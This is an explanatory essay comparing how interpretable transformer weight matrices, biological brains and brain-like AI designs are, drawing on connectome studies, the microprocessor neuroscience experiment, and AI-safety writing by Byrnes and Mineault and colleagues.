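Critics of modern AI often call neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices", and some want developers to build AI from something easier to read. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a better alternative probably doesn't exist. The argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence probably needs a huge number of simple, connected units. Animals on distant branches of the evolutionary tree became intelligent by adding neurons. Engineers spent decades writing specialized programs for translation, speech and vision, and neural networks overtook them within a few years.
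2. Among the connected systems known to work, matrix operations that run in step are the easiest to interpret. Biological neurons fire at their own times and learn from the timing of spikes, which would make their computation much harder to follow.
3. Weights stored in physical devices would add another obstacle, since even reading the strength of one connection could take a great deal of work.
4. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from the world. People write about everything that exists and much that doesn't, so any model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would need an equally complicated picture of it.

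The post adds that "inscrutable" describes people's ignorance of the matrices rather than a property of the matrices themselves. Tycho Brahe's tables of astronomical data might have looked impossible to interpret in 1600, but Kepler used them to find the laws of planetary motion.

The post acknowledges that its first step rests on a pattern, not a proof. The fourth step now looks too strong, because Cammarata's image network became far easier to interpret when only its architecture changed. The data determines how much a network has to learn, but the architecture affects how neatly the network stores what it learns. However, Cammarata's network and OpenAI's weight-sparse models still use matrices, so they don't weaken the claim that matrices are easier to read than spikes or physical weights.

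### Modules, and designs that evolution never tried

Critics of the post accept that individual synapses are harder to read than weights, but they argue that brains are easier to understand on a larger scale. The substantia nigra, a small region that helps control movement, is in the same place and does much the same job across people and even across species. Neurons form most of their long-range connections before birth and can later move the ends of those connections only slightly. In a transformer, by contrast, a function can end up anywhere or be spread across several layers, and it may end up somewhere else if the model is trained again.

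Stable modules would make a brain easier to monitor. Someone with electrodes in the brain's fear circuits might learn to feel less fear, but probably couldn't move the same fear to a region without electrodes. This is a thought experiment, and it works best for evolutionarily old, specialized regions. Intelligent animals tend to have more of the flexible tissue found in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Neuroscientists disagree about how flexible this tissue is, but fixed wiring doesn't guarantee fixed functions, since an artificial network with fixed wiring can learn very different tasks by changing the strengths of its connections.

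*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* gives the modular view some support. It models how activity would spread through a fruit fly's brain and finds that the activity divides among small groups of neurons that have little effect on one another. But other analyses of fly wiring found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could let signals spread widely. Researchers would have to stimulate neurons in living flies to find out whether activity stays within the groups.

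Critics also point out that evolution never selected brains for being readable, so engineers who aimed for readability might do better. They could build one part of a system to model the world and another to judge outcomes, and limit what passes between them. Both parts might be hard to read, but researchers would know where to look for dangerous goals. Spikes might also matter less than the post assumes. In SpikingBrain, for example, they add up to ordinary integers.

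This is a good reason to think that readable designs are possible, but a weak reason to expect companies that want to save energy to build them. OpenAI's researchers put readability first in their weight-sparse models, which needed far more computation as a result.

### Testing neuroscience on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether better access would be enough to understand a brain. They applied neuroscience's standard methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers that engineers understand completely. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

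The researchers treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors.

| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" | The chip has one physical type |
| Disable transistors one at a time | 186 mattered for only one game | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Compare activity with screen brightness | A few transistors tracked it closely | They don't directly control it |
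| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | No effect of the accumulator on the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect them |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some matched the clock and the read-write signal | These signals reveal little about how the chip processes information |

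The 186 transistors show how a correct finding can mislead. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only game that has to carry a digit during an addition as it starts up. Disabling a transistor in the carry circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong. A researcher might call it the Donkey Kong transistor, although it is part of an adder.

Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then changes a stored value or communicates with the outside world. None of the methods revealed this. Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods would not be enough to understand the brain, even with unlimited data.

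The result also matters for AI researchers, who use similar tools and could make the same mistake. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) compare switching neurons on or off to ablation and activation patching, and decoding brain activity to probing. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model that seems to handle medicine could, like the Donkey Kong transistors, have a function that isn't specific to the task it appears to serve.

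But the experiment was a hard test for these methods. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so Jonas and Kording studied only how the games started up. They also didn't control which instructions the chip was running, and they say this control would have made the damage experiments far more meaningful. AI researchers have it when they use activation patching. Processors are also unusually fragile. Disabling one transistor stopped at least one game in 55% of cases, while brains and large neural networks usually tolerate the loss of a single unit.

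### What brain maps have explained

Neuroscientists now have wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for whole brains. They published the first, for a worm with 302 neurons, almost 40 years ago. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* describes the 2024 map of a female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 15.1 million connections. A 2026 map of a male fly also includes the nerve cord and covers 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system includes all 166,000 neurons*.

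Researchers have used these maps to explain how some neural circuits work. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the wiring to predict that six types of neurons belong to a circuit that helps flies see shapes. According to *Connectomes*, a review by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), recordings from living flies later confirmed the predicted role of three of these types. The review also reports that researchers have worked out how a fly stops walking. Some neurons block the brain's commands to walk, while others act as a brake in the nerve cord.

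Kyllmann and Keesey call connectomes "necessary but rarely sufficient". A map counts the synapses between two neurons but doesn't measure how strongly one affects the other. Researchers can only predict whether a connection excites or inhibits, and they are sometimes wrong. Most maps leave out direct electrical connections between cells. They also record a dead animal's brain at a single moment, so they can't show how learning changed the connections or how chemical signals such as dopamine alter a circuit's behavior. One wiring diagram can therefore support many patterns of activity, although *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* notes that recordings from a few neurons can narrow them down.

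Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tested how well a simulation based on the fly's wiring can predict neural activity. They simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with 1.5 million connections taken from wiring maps. The maps left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds, so the researchers set them by training the simulation to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of brain activity.

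The researchers trained 50 versions of the simulation. Together, the best ones correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neurons responds more to light or to dark, and they identified the fly's known motion detectors. When the researchers kept the wiring but chose the unknown numbers at random, the simulation still predicted the responses to light and dark well, but not which direction of motion each detector prefers. Training on the task with only a rough map of which neuron types connect also gave poor predictions. So the researchers needed both a detailed map and knowledge of what the circuit is for.

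AI researchers start with more information than the fly study had, because they know every weight and the exact training objective. They already have what the fly study produced, a working simulation that predicts each neuron's activity but whose 1.5 million connections still have to be explained. The study also found that wiring predicts activity better when each neuron has few connections, as in real brains. This sparsity is an advantage of the brain's design, but AI researchers need it less because they can read every weight.

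Maps of mouse brains have explained much less. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes the largest dataset, which covers about a cubic millimeter. It combines a map of more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses with recordings of about 75,000 neurons from the same mouse as it watched videos. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used this dataset to show that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even after accounting for how close together their branches run. They found the same pattern in artificial recurrent networks trained on a simple task, where removing connections between similar neurons hurt performance more than removing random connections.

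This rule describes which neurons tend to connect, but not what any circuit computes. It also comes from one mouse and only 148 neurons whose outgoing branches people had checked by hand. A map of the whole mouse brain would take up about an exabyte, roughly the storage of a million laptops.

### Poor access or difficult design

Much of what makes brains hard to study would disappear if they ran on a digital computer. Mineault and colleagues report that by 2024, scientists had recorded almost every neuron at once only in worms and zebrafish. In mice, they had recorded up to a million neurons, about 1% of the total. The tools for changing the activity of chosen neurons are also crude compared with activation patching. The table sorts the main obstacles by whether they come from poor access or from the brain itself.

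| Obstacle in the brain | Cause | In a brain-like AI on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings are noisy and cover few neurons | Access | Gone |
| Scientists can't measure most connection strengths | Access | Gone |
| Scientists can't set a neuron to an exact value | Access | Gone |
| Nobody can copy a brain or return it to an earlier state | Access | Gone |
| One neuron can take part in several functions | Design | May remain |
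| Feedback loops obscure what caused what | Design | Remains |
| Connections change with experience | Design | Remains if the system learns during use |
| Thoughts don't appear as text | Design | Remains unless developers add written reasoning |

Digital access would make even the last four problems easier. For example, a lab could save a copy of a learning system every hour and compare the copies to find out what had changed.

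Size is a separate obstacle. Mineault and colleagues say the human neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, has about 100 trillion connections, 36 times as many as the weights in Kimi K3. A brain-like AI might not need that many, but one with equally broad knowledge would still have a lot to interpret.

The brain may also be easier to read in some ways. Neurons with similar roles often sit close together, and Mineault and colleagues cite evidence that artificial networks store information in a more tangled way than brains do. Cammarata's findings cast some doubt on that comparison, because they suggest neurons in ordinary language models are less tangled than researchers had assumed.

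Neuroscience's slow progress is weak evidence that a brain-like AI would be unreadable, because poor access to the brain explains much of it. But the microprocessor study shows that good access isn't enough without suitable methods. A digital brain-like AI would be much easier to interpret than a brain, but probably harder than a transformer, since most interpretability methods rely on computation that proceeds layer by layer.

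### Copying how the brain learns

Brain-like AI doesn't have to imitate the brain's hardware. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that developers could copy the brain's high-level learning algorithms and ignore its spikes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad, human-like abilities.)

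Byrnes expects the brain to do some simple things in extremely complicated ways. One example is producing a rhythm, which a programmer can do in a single line of code. In lobsters and other crustaceans, a group of about 30 neurons produces one. According to a book that Byrnes quotes but hasn't checked, scientists have known the neurons' wiring for decades and still can't fully explain how the group works.

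Another example is a circuit of 37 logic gates that a computer evolved by trial and error in the 1990s. It used stray electrical effects and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. A network trained on one analog device might also behave differently on another.

Byrnes sees the neocortex as a fairly uniform machine that learns to predict the world and choose rewarding actions. He argues that anything it does to improve its predictions should have an explanation that people can understand and program. He concludes that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to discover than those of a worm with 100 neurons, since any detail of the worm could be an accident or an adaptation to some rare event, while human intelligence is a known set of abilities that researchers can aim for. Byrnes admits that this view rests partly on intuition and that many neuroscientists disagree.

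On this view, saving energy gives developers little reason to copy spikes. In the comments, a reader objected that robots with brain-sized computers would eventually need neuromorphic chips. Byrnes replied that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. That would be 200 kilowatts, which would cost about $17 an hour at the electricity price in Epoch AI's example of an American data center. Both could be right, since a robot, unlike a data center, has to carry its power supply.

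Someone who knew a system's learning algorithm still wouldn't know what the system had learned. Researchers know exactly how training adjusts a transformer's weights, but they still need probes and circuit tracing to find out what the weights do. According to Mineault and colleagues, Byrnes estimates that 96% of the brain learns its contents from scratch and considers the result in an adult too complex to understand directly. Byrnes would rather study the training data, the learning algorithm and the innate drives that steer learning. Most of these drives are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and they include the ones behind human social and moral instincts. Developers could then give an AI an edited version of these drives.

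### Learning safety from the brain

Mineault and colleagues are more optimistic about studying the brain in detail. They point out that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people often cooperate, understand what others mean and cope with unfamiliar situations. They assess seven ways to transfer such strengths to AI, from training models on brain recordings to simulating whole brains.

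One goal is robustness. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay by one of the roadmap's authors, shows a photo of a chihuahua with added noise too faint for people to notice. An AI model confidently labels the photo a microwave. If researchers knew why human vision resists this kind of noise, they might be able to build that resistance into AI.

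Another goal is to learn how brains acquire values, which overlaps with Byrnes's plan. A young songbird memorizes its tutor's song and compares its own attempts with that memory. Its dopamine neurons fire more when an attempt sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. The bird has learned a standard from another bird and turned it into a reward. Something similar might explain how people acquire cultural values, but Mineault and colleagues say scientists still know little about the drives behind affection and social behavior. Inferring drives from behavior is also difficult because different sets of drives can lead to the same actions.

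The roadmap recommends copying only selected human traits because some are unsafe. People fight wars, for example, and favor their own groups. The roadmap also doesn't depend on brains being readable, since only two of its seven proposals aim to make AI easier to check. One would build more structured models of thinking, and the other would apply neuroscience's methods to artificial networks. Mineault and colleagues concede that interpretability researchers may already have absorbed most of what those methods offer, and they see more promise in using AI interpretability to study brains.

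Recurrent networks may be an exception. Neuroscientists have strong tools for studying systems whose state changes over time, but according to the roadmap, these tools had few uses in AI after transformers replaced most recurrent models. The roadmap was published in 2024, before Moonshot and Alibaba gave most of the layers in their large models a running memory. Interpretability tools for reading that memory are still poor, so methods from neuroscience could help.

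Byrnes thinks that developers could build AGI without understanding human social instincts, and that those instincts will be harder to work out than the neocortex's learning algorithm. If so, developers could learn how to build a powerful brain-like AI before they learn how to give it humane goals. Pressure to save energy wouldn't correct this, because a company can adopt sparse activity, spikes and local memory without learning why people care about one another.
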